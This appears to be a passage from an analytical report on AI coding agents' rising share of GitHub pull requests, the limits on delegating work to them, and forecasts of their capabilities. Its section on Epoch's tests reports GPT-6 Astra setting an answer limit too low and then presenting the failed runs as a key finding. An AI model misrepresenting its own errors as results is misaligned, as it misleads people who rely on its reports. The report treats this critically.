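The amount of code can rise much more than the amount of useful work. In October 2025 a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce "lots of very low value code".

That guess has held up fairly well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). The two estimates use different baselines, and a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers,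 but both are far smaller than the 45-fold rise in code.

METR's estimate is the best outside check available because METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Readers can't verify the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

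### Are these companies early or just unusual?

The best reason to treat these firms as early indicators is that the rest of GitHub has been moving the same way. Cloud agents alone made 35% of Cursor's merged pull requests in February, when all detected agents drafted under a fifth of those on GitHub. By September the GitHub share had passed 40%. The two shares are measured differently, but Cursor's February figure would have made GitHub's later rise less surprising.

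Stripe is a more persuasive example than the firms that sell agents because it has less to gain from exaggerating what they can do, although both of its articles end by advertising jobs. Its code is also a hard test, with hundreds of millions of lines, mostly in an uncommon variety of Ruby, and many in-house libraries that no public model was trained on. If agents can write acceptable changes there, the age and size of a codebase probably won't stop other companies from using them.

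But Stripe had advantages that most companies lack. It built its isolated machines for human engineers long before coding agents existed, and it already had three million tests. Ruth's restaurant has a handful of tests and no team to maintain an agent. Anthropic's staff use the company's most capable models extensively. They are also experts, and in the study of Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

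Companies also decide which numbers to publish and when, and a company whose agents had disappointed it would be unlikely to announce that. In September 2026, Port's page still listed Stripe's February count as the latest. The number may have stalled, or Stripe may not have written another article.

Anthropic's motives are the most complicated. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers shares for sale, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A high share of code written by Claude makes that plan more convincing to investors. But investors can sue over false statements in the filing, so the 90% figure is probably accurate by whatever definition Anthropic used.

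These companies seem reasonable guides to how much code agents will write at other well-equipped firms. They are much weaker guides to how many tasks agents will choose, because even at Stripe an engineer starts each run, although the company could apparently automate that step. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor its measurements, including the share of work that Claude leads. For a sample of that work, the evaluators could ask who first decided it should be done.

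## What holds further delegation back?

An agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but someone still has to review it, combine it with other changes, and pay for the machines that test it. These demands slow the merging of pull requests more than the opening of them. Agents are still much worse at deciding what matters than at carrying out a clear task, which is the bigger obstacle to letting them choose the work.

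### Reviewers' time

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and strangers can usually submit pull requests to these projects. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open-source programs, argues that pull requests have become much easier to create but still take a person about as long to review.

Suppose Ruth maintains a free calendar library in her spare time. Strangers' agents send her ten pull requests a week, each takes her 15 minutes to judge, and two are worth merging. She spends 150 minutes on reviews, or 75 minutes for each useful change. If she could have prompted her own agent to make each change and checked its work in 30 minutes, the contributions take more of her time than they save. When people wrote changes by hand, a contribution could save her hours of programming.

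Some maintainers describe this problem from experience. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says enthusiastic users were already sending many pull requests that needed almost identical reviews, and that AI sped this up. Vincent Koc says OpenClaw, a project for running AI agents, had to build its own bots to fight spam. GitHub chose these comments to promote a new feature, but it also admits in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) that the rapid rise in contributions has strained several communities.

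None of this measures how many hours maintainers lose. A shortage of reviewers also hasn't stopped merging across GitHub as a whole. According to CodeRabbit's *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request*, developers merged 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and 90 million in March 2026. But many people merge their own work, so we can learn little from that total about volunteers who review work from strangers.

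Some projects have rules that restrict agents. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions, which gave its maintainers a reason to close crabby-rathbun's pull request in February. Such a rule is hard to enforce when an agent works under a person's name and leaves no signature. Maintainers who guess may also reject work that a person wrote.

GitHub's own controls avoid this difficulty because they apply to everyone without permission to change the repository, whether or not they use an agent. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a less drastic option, which limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards the limit of the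 person using it, but drafts don't. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

The limit makes contributors do some of the judging. If Ruth's contributors sent only their best four pull requests, and those included both useful ones, she would spend 30 minutes of reviewing per useful change instead of 75. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, another agent project, says the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again.

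Maintainers can exempt people they trust from GitHub's limit on open pull requests per user. In an August discussion among developers of the mapping software GRASS, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) preferred to exempt nobody unless the limit caused friction. The project would then still have some protection if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

A per-project limit on pull requests does little to stop an agent that opens them in many projects. The agent Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects, so a limit of one per project would have held back at most eight. GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch people who spread pull requests across many repositories.

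The best reply to the maintainers' complaint is that software can do much of the sorting. A bot can reject a change that fails its tests or duplicates another before a person sees it. In 2025, AI agents were already the only reviewers on most of the agent pull requests that were reviewed in AIDev's popular projects. GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt contributors who have an older account, belong to the organisation, or have already had a pull request merged there.

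Screening of this kind would favour contributors with a record, but agents can build a record too. A rule based on earlier merges would have let Kai Gritun past the limit in every project that had accepted its work. That may be the right result if its work was good. But tests can't show whether a project wants a change. One bot submitted an improvement that matplotlib's maintainers were saving for a new programmer, which it could not have learned from any test.

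Limits on open pull requests directly slow how quickly agents' work is submitted, but only for outsiders contributing to public projects. They don't stop Ruth from letting an agent choose work in her own repository. Most agent-drafted pull requests are probably in private repositories, where contributors usually have permission to change the code. There, a shortage of reviewers mainly delays merging or tempts developers to merge without reading. It may also discourage a company from running agents on a schedule, since someone must review each proposal.

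### Colliding work

Reviewing one change at a time also becomes harder when agents work on several at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) found that 79.4% of the agent-written pull requests in the detailed part of AIDev were open at the same time as another in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same type of agent, such as two runs of Codex.

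Overlap is harmless if the agents change different things. But suppose Ruth starts two agents on Monday morning, one to fix the crash caused by blank phone numbers and the other to make the form accept numbers from abroad. Each works on its own branch, and both edit the line that reads the phone number.

| Version | The line that reads the phone number |
|---|---|
| Main version on Monday morning | `phone = form.phone.strip()` |
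| Branch that handles blank numbers | `phone = (form.phone or "").strip()` |
| Branch that handles foreign numbers | `phone = add_country_code(form.phone)` |

Both branches can pass their tests, because neither contains the other agent's change. Tom merges the fix for blank numbers. When he tries to merge the other branch, Git, the program that tracks versions, compares three copies of the line: Monday morning's, the one now in the main version, and the one on the branch. If only one side had changed the line since Monday morning, Git would keep that change. Here both sides changed it in different ways, so Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to write a line that handles both blank and foreign numbers.

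To see how often this happens, Xu and colleagues took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two branches. They could test 716 pairs. The branches conflicted in 19.8% of the pairs from the same type of agent and 41.7% of the pairs from different types. Only 115 pairs came from different types, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

In about 27% of the conflicts that Git reported, one branch had deleted or moved a file that the other had edited, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents. Most of the affected files contained the program's own code. Only 3.9% were lists of dependencies, though one might expect several agents to edit those at once.

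A pull request that overlaps with several others has several chances to conflict. If each pair had a 19.8% chance of conflicting, and the chances were independent, a pull request open alongside three others would conflict with at least one of them about 48% of the time (1 − 0.802³). The chances probably aren't independent, since a pull request that changes a file everyone edits is likely to conflict with all three.

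The 79.4% figure makes agents' work look more crowded than it often is. If someone forgets about an open pull request for four months, it overlaps with every other one opened in the repository during that time. The ten busiest repositories also accounted for 91.4% of overlapping pairs, and only 40.2% of repositories had any overlap.

The conflict rate may overstate how often two agents' work conflicts, because Xu and colleagues merged whole branches. If one branch began a week after the other, it also contained whatever the project had merged in that week, and some of the conflicts may have come from those changes rather than from the second agent's work. The rate also leaves out changes that contradict each other in meaning, which Git doesn't detect. For example, one agent might allow blank phone numbers while another, in a different file, adds a text-message reminder for every customer.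 The branches would merge without a conflict, but the site would crash the first time it tried to text someone who left no number.

The study also doesn't compare agents with people, so we can't tell whether agents collide more often than programmers on a busy team would. Its data end in July 2025, before the newer tools for coordinating agents came out.

Those tools are the main reason to think this limit is temporary. Since nearly all the overlaps involved one type of agent, a single company could often fix the problem by showing each agent what the others are changing. Cursor's Projects already have a coordinating agent that hands out the work. When a conflict occurs, an agent can try to resolve it and rerun the tests, though Ruth then has another change to check.

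Projects can also use a merge queue, which lines up approved pull requests and merges them in order. GitHub has been improving its queue for repositories that handle thousands of pull requests a day. On 23 April 2026, a fault in the queue caused some merges to undo changes that the project had already accepted. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, according to GitHub, which couldn't safely repair all of them automatically. That is a tiny part of GitHub's traffic, but a project that merges changes faster than people can read them depends heavily on its merge queue.

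Collisions slow the merging of pull requests but not their opening, because each agent can finish without knowing about the other. They also make it harder to let agents choose their own work. When Ruth chooses both tasks, she can see that they involve the same phone number and have them done one after the other. If two scheduled agents choose them overnight, nobody makes that comparison unless the project has a coordinator.

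### Capacity and cost

More pull requests also require more computing capacity. A single one can involve GitHub's storage, search, notifications, permissions, automated checks and several databases, so growth strains many systems at once. GitHub is therefore designing for thirty times its February 2026 scale.

Capacity for thirty times the load might not be enough for long. GitHub's counts imply that the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.75 from March to September, if agents' share was below half. At that pace, the total would reach thirty times its March level between late 2027 and mid-2028. Pull requests are only a rough guide to the load, and growth could easily slow before then.

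GitHub has struggled to keep up so far. GitHub (2026) describes five incidents in August that lasted about 33 hours in total, although most affected only some services. On 6 August, a routine update briefly reduced capacity that was already close to its limit, causing problems for almost eleven hours. On 26 August, a burst of activity overloaded a database used by GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated checks. GitHub said its shared infrastructure had "not kept up" with the growth of Actions.

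During such an incident, an agent may still be able to open a pull request, but Tom can't merge it if the project requires checks that won't run. The disruption may be worse for agents that start by themselves. GitHub couldn't automatically replay some of the events from 6 August, so people had to trigger them again. If one of those events was meant to start an agent, it presumably stayed idle, and Ruth might not have noticed for some time.

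Agents aren't to blame for every outage. The merge queue fault in April was a software error, and GitHub thought a botnet had probably caused an overload of its search system four days later. Two of the August incidents began with outside suppliers. The monthly count of incidents doesn't rise steadily either. GitHub (2026) reported ten in April, and *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two in September and eight in October. The count also treats a brief slowdown the same as a day without automated checks.

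GitHub is adding capacity, which is a good reason to expect the outages to delay further delegation rather than limit it permanently. It is moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It also sent a third of Actions jobs to machines with spare capacity, which cut peak processor use on one part of the system from 98% to 80% and, by GitHub's estimate, gained it three months. Agent-drafted pull requests rose about sixfold between March and September despite the outages, so the lack of capacity can't have limited how many were opened very much.

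Cost may also hold back delegation. Every pull request can trigger automated tests, and Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* links the new limits to the cost of running those tests as well as to maintainers' workload. Running the agent also costs money.

Usage-based pricing discourages customers from letting agents look for their own work more than it discourages them from having agents write code. If each run costs $2 and the agent usually fixes a bug at the first attempt, fixing a bug Ruth already knows about costs her about $2. If the agent searches the code every night and finds something worth changing once in twenty nights, each useful change costs her $40. She might pay for the known fix but turn off the nightly search. A fixed monthly fee has the opposite effect, because an extra search costs the customer nothing until she reaches a limit.

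Cheaper models would weaken this restraint. At 20 cents a run, the nightly search would cost $4 for each useful change. The time Ruth spends reading the useless changes would then probably become the larger expense.

### Choosing and judging work

Even if runs were cheaper and reviews faster, agents might still be unable to tell what work is worth doing. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, has tested a similar ability by giving models the work its own staff do.

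In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then graded the results against a list of what it expects from its staff.

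Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a single unmet requirement can make software useless. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

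The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement, for example to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

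An agent choosing its own software work could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose Ruth asks one to look through the booking records for problems and fix the most important one. Its search runs out of time before it reaches the weekend's records, so it concludes that nobody can book at weekends and opens a pull request that rewrites a working calendar. The code might be excellent and pass every test, but the agent was wrong to decide that the calendar needed fixing.

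Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

These tests cover one employer, a small number of tasks and little ordinary software maintenance. Each model also got only one attempt, whereas an agent on GitHub can revise its work after a review. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can be trusted to repair a failed software test every night. They are better evidence about jobs where the agent must decide which of many possible problems matters, and they suggest that a person should still make that choice.

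The strongest reply is that the models are improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models could barely finish Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, and six months later won more than nine in ten attempts at its easiest setting. A game has a clear winner, though, so this is weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. Progress can also look slow until a model becomes good enough to use without correction. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that job. Software work may go the same way, with developers handing over one kind of decision at a time. They will probably hand over failed tests and known security holes early, because a clear rule defines the problem and the agent can check whether it is fixed. A decision about whether the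 restaurant needs a waiting list or a better menu page is much harder to check.

Weak judgement mainly limits how much work agents start themselves, because people need to trust an agent's choices before they let it choose the work. It also slows merging when reviewers have to check whether a change was needed as well as whether it works. It doesn't slow the opening of pull requests, and may even increase it, since an agent that can't tell which problems matter can propose fixes for all of them.

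Letting agents propose work for people to accept or reject is a reasonable compromise, and Jules already does this with its suggested tasks. But reviewing proposals takes time, and developers will be tempted to have a second agent choose between them. There is reason to be careful about that, because the models in Epoch's tests did worse on tasks that needed judgement, and choosing between proposals needs judgement. If both agents run on the same model, the second may approve a bad idea for the same reasons the first proposed it.

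## What do forecasts say about further delegation?

Most of the forecasts made in early 2026 underestimated how quickly agents would improve. They predict how much code agents will produce or how long a task an agent can finish, so we can infer little from them about how often agents will choose the work themselves.

### Forecasts that we can check

In February, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, put Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub at 4%. It expected Claude Code to account for at least 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*).

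With less than four weeks left, the projection looks about right. In October, 23.5% of public pull requests carried Claude Code's signature, according to Amplifying's monthly count. Its measured share of commits could be higher, because Claude Code often skips the pull request, or lower, because merging can remove its signature. The projection is also ambiguous, since it starts from public commits and ends with "all daily commits". If that includes commits to private repositories, only GitHub could check the projection.

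AI World found agents on 2% of pull requests to critical open-source projects in October 2025 and on 10% in May 2026. It projected that at that pace agents would write more pull requests than people within a year (by June 2027), though it called this "seemingly unrealistic".

In October there was one agent pull request for every 49 others, and in May there was one for every nine. The ratio of agent pull requests to others therefore rose 5.4-fold in seven months. It would have to rise another ninefold for the two to be equal. If it kept rising at the same pace, that would take about nine months, and agents would pass people around February 2027.

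AI World also reported that people's own pull requests had fallen for two consecutive months since March. But code production dips every April, according to the article, so part of the decline was probably seasonal. Before the decline, people's pull requests had risen from about 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months. If they rise again, agents will take longer to catch up.

The third forecast came from Kyle Daigle of GitHub. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in April that there were now 275 million commits a week, which put GitHub on pace for 14 billion in 2026 "if growth remains linear (spoiler: it won't)". Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) reported this as a fourteenfold rise from Daigle's 2025 total of 1 billion, which doesn't match GitHub's later count.

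According to Rojas, GitHub's Octoverse report shows that commits rose only about 2.7 times, from 12.9 billion in the year ending September 2025 to 34.3 billion in the following year. EconoTimes reports 7.38 billion commits in September 2026 alone, more than half of what Daigle projected for the whole year.

Daigle's two numbers may not match each other either. A total of 12.9 billion a year is 248 million a week, close to the 275 million a week he gave for April 2026. Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* (2026) cites a similar figure from GitHub that spring, 1.4 billion commits a month. So Daigle's weekly number may have used something like the broad definition in Octoverse, while his total for 2025 used a narrower one. In that case, his 14 billion was much too low, and the fourteenfold rise that readers took from it was much too high.

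Pushes, which are uploads of one or more commits, are safer to forecast because GitHub recalculated its counts for 2024 and 2025 with matching definitions before comparing them with 2026.

### Extending the share

GitHub has published the agent-drafted share of pull requests for two months, 17% in March and over 40% in September. Forecasters often extend such numbers with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that often describes how a new product spreads. Using this curve means assuming, as in the AI World calculation, that the ratio of agent-drafted pull requests to all others grows by the same factor every month.

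In March that ratio was 17 to 83, or 0.205. In September, taking the share as exactly 40%, it was 40 to 60, or 0.667. It therefore grew by about 21.7% a month. After *m* months from March 2026, the ratio *r* and the share *s* would be:

*r* = 0.205 × 1.217^*m*

*s* = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

Agents draft half of all pull requests when *r* reaches 1, around November 2026. They draft 80% when it reaches 4, around June 2027, and 90% when it reaches 9, around October 2027.

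This curve assumes that agents' share can rise to 100%. If it can't go above 70%, the share is 0.7 × *q* ÷ (1 + *q*), where *q* is 0.32 in March and grows by about 27% a month. The capped curve also gives 17% in March and 40% in September. It reaches 50% within three weeks of the original curve doing so, but it never reaches 80%.

| Month | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6% | 5% |
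| March 2026 | 17% | 17% |
| September 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| December 2026 | 55% | 51% |
| March 2027 | 68% | 59% |
| June 2027 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2027 | 88% | 67% |

Two data points are too few to show which of these curves is right. Once someone picks a ceiling, the two known shares determine the curve's level in March and its speed, and there is no third share to test the ceiling. A curve of this kind can fit both shares with any ceiling above 40%, including 45%, in which case agents would never draft half.

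The two curves differ by only about one percentage point in September 2025, and GitHub's count of agent pull requests for that month is too rough to show which fits better. The count does rule out a straight line, which would put the share at −6%. The curves are still close together in December 2026 and don't separate enough for a new figure from GitHub to help distinguish them until sometime in 2027.

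The dates also depend on the exact share behind "more than 40%". If the September share was 43%, the first curve would reach 80% in early May 2027 instead of June. A bigger worry is that growth hasn't been as smooth as the curves, since GitHub described a jump in activity around June.

The share of pull requests opened by agents could have a ceiling because some developers keep writing their own changes. But it had room to grow before 2026. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI but only 31% used coding agents.

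Incomplete detection could also limit the share GitHub measures. By the rough upper estimate based on Louis Abraham's study of wording, GitHub detected only about 60% of agent-drafted pull requests in September. At that detection rate, the measured share would level off at about 60% even if agents drafted every pull request on the site.

### How long a task agents can finish

Another way to forecast delegation is to ask what agents will be able to do. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR first estimates the time a human expert needs for each task in a large set. METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which that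 chance is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could affect the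 doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so their recent doublings probably represent more progress than some of the earlier ones.

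In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The website AI Productivity reports that she then expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

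Her original forecast now looks better than the revision. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in late November will become about 35 by the end of December, which is within her January range. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough. The estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A tenfold rise each year means doubling every 3.6 months, so growth hadn't slowed by November.

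The panel forecasts did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between 20 April and 11 May. It asked how long a task a model would, by the end of the year, be able to complete 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

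The panel also forecast when models would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. If the 80% horizon has grown as fast as the 50% horizon since May, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

### From "can do it half the time" to "may start it"

O'Laughlin and colleagues argue that each doubling of the time horizon lets agents take on more work. In their examples, an agent with a horizon of 30 minutes can complete snippets of code, one with 4.8 hours can reorganise a module, and one with several days can automate an entire audit. This is a plausible account of what people might delegate, but an agent that chooses its own work needs more than a long horizon.

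A 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails at half of the 27-hour tasks. It does much better on short ones. In early spring, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at 50% success was about 12 hours, while the best 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. If the same relationship holds at 27 hours, a logistic curve gives roughly these results:

| How long the task takes a person | How often the agent succeeds |
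|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 3.4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 95% |

A 50% success rate can be more than enough when a person would otherwise have to do the work. Suppose a change to the booking calendar would take Ruth three hours, while writing a prompt and checking the agent's result would take her 30 minutes. She spends the 30 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds, but a success spares her the three hours. Delegating therefore saves her time on average if the agent succeeds more than one time in six (30 ÷ 180).

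Now suppose an agent proposes a small improvement that Ruth never planned to make. If a good improvement is worth 40 minutes of her time and each proposal takes her 30 minutes to check, at least three in four proposals must be good to justify the checking (30 ÷ 40). This may partly explain why agents could draft over 40% of pull requests while people still chose most of the tasks.

METR's tasks also begin after someone has decided what needs doing. Suppose an agent searches Ruth's code every night for a job that would take her an hour. It completes 90% of the jobs it picks, but only 30% of the jobs it picks are worth doing, so 27 of every 100 runs are useful. Doubling its time horizon would raise the completion rate to about 94% and useful runs to 28. If it instead chose better, so that 60% of its jobs were worth doing, 54 runs would be useful.

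Like Epoch's tests, METR's November update found models weaker at tasks that depend on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. This task is close to choosing work, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

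The article also suggests why the gap might last. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling without agents getting much better at deciding what a project needs.

Even when people choose the tasks, agents seem to do worse at work than in tests. OpenAI says that when its staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best models succeed slightly more often than that on METR's tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

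Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. He estimates that the models' general capability scores imply horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He converted the expected horizons from a different index rather than using METR measurements, so these multiples could be very inaccurate.

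Naam himself discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, and no benchmark would include those. Researchers may also delegate vaguer or harder jobs than METR can put in a test. These are fair points, but a developer's repository has vague and impossible requests too. If the booking site's manager asks for "a faster website", the agent has to work out which page is slow and how fast it needs to be.

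Automated tests can also accept work that a person would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for ignoring a project's conventions. Newer models may do better, but Tom would still need to read what they submit.

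### Why outside experts and AI companies disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to take over most professional work much later than AI companies' targets suggest. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' median answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

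OpenAI expects to automate its own field much sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that the system often fails at tasks that long.

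The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the companies, predicts even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
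| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | By March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | An AI research staff preferable to the best human one | 2027 |

Some of the difference comes from the definitions. The survey's definition requires an AI to be good at both machine-learning research and law, and an AI could excel at the first while still being a poor lawyer. The survey also closed in May, before agents' share of pull requests rose sharply.

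The panel has been moving in the same direction as the companies, but slowly. In mid-2025, 38% of experts thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity. Nine months later, 53% of the same experts thought so.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much faster. In August its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

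That surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress than the model predicted, but also to distrust the new dates, because they depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and a speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x wouldn't have surprised METR. One of the group's other methods extends Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI has automated, and gives a date of late 2027. Like GitHub's share, that graph could level off without much warning.

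The group's forecast for software work is closer to what coding agents do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to predict when this would happen. But the company's managers and researchers could still choose every task, so an early date for the Automated Coder wouldn't necessarily mean that agents start much of the work.

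OpenAI plans to leave that choice to people for now. In the September post, the company says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Its goal for 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision.

The fast forecasts seem to be the better guide to how much work agents will be able to do, since progress overtook the panel's short-term forecasts within months. Employees of AI companies can also see unreleased models, though their employers benefit from high expectations. The slower forecasts may be more accurate about agents choosing the work themselves, because models have made the least visible progress in judgement.

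### A question for forecasters

Forecasters can't yet bet on how much work agents start, because no company publishes the number that would settle the question. The agent-drafted share is the best substitute, and GitHub will probably report it again in autumn 2027. A usable question would be:

**Will agents have drafted at least 75% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2027?**

- The answer depends on GitHub's own figure for pull requests whose first draft came from a detected agent, in public and private repositories together. GitHub must publish it by 31 December 2027.
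- If GitHub gives only a minimum, such as "more than 70%", forecasters treat the minimum as the share.
- If GitHub recalculates the share for September 2026 and the result is below 40% or above 45%, the question is void, because GitHub has probably changed what it counts.
- If GitHub doesn't publish a share for that month, the question is also void. A count of public repositories can't replace it, since most agent-drafted pull requests are in private ones.

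The two curves predict 88% and 67% for that month, on either side of the 75% threshold. A probability of about 40% that the share will reach the threshold seems reasonable. The share would have to keep climbing at nearly its mid-2026 pace for another year, and GitHub would have to detect most of the agents responsible. But the figure could rise quickly if detection improves or if companies let agents start work on a schedule.
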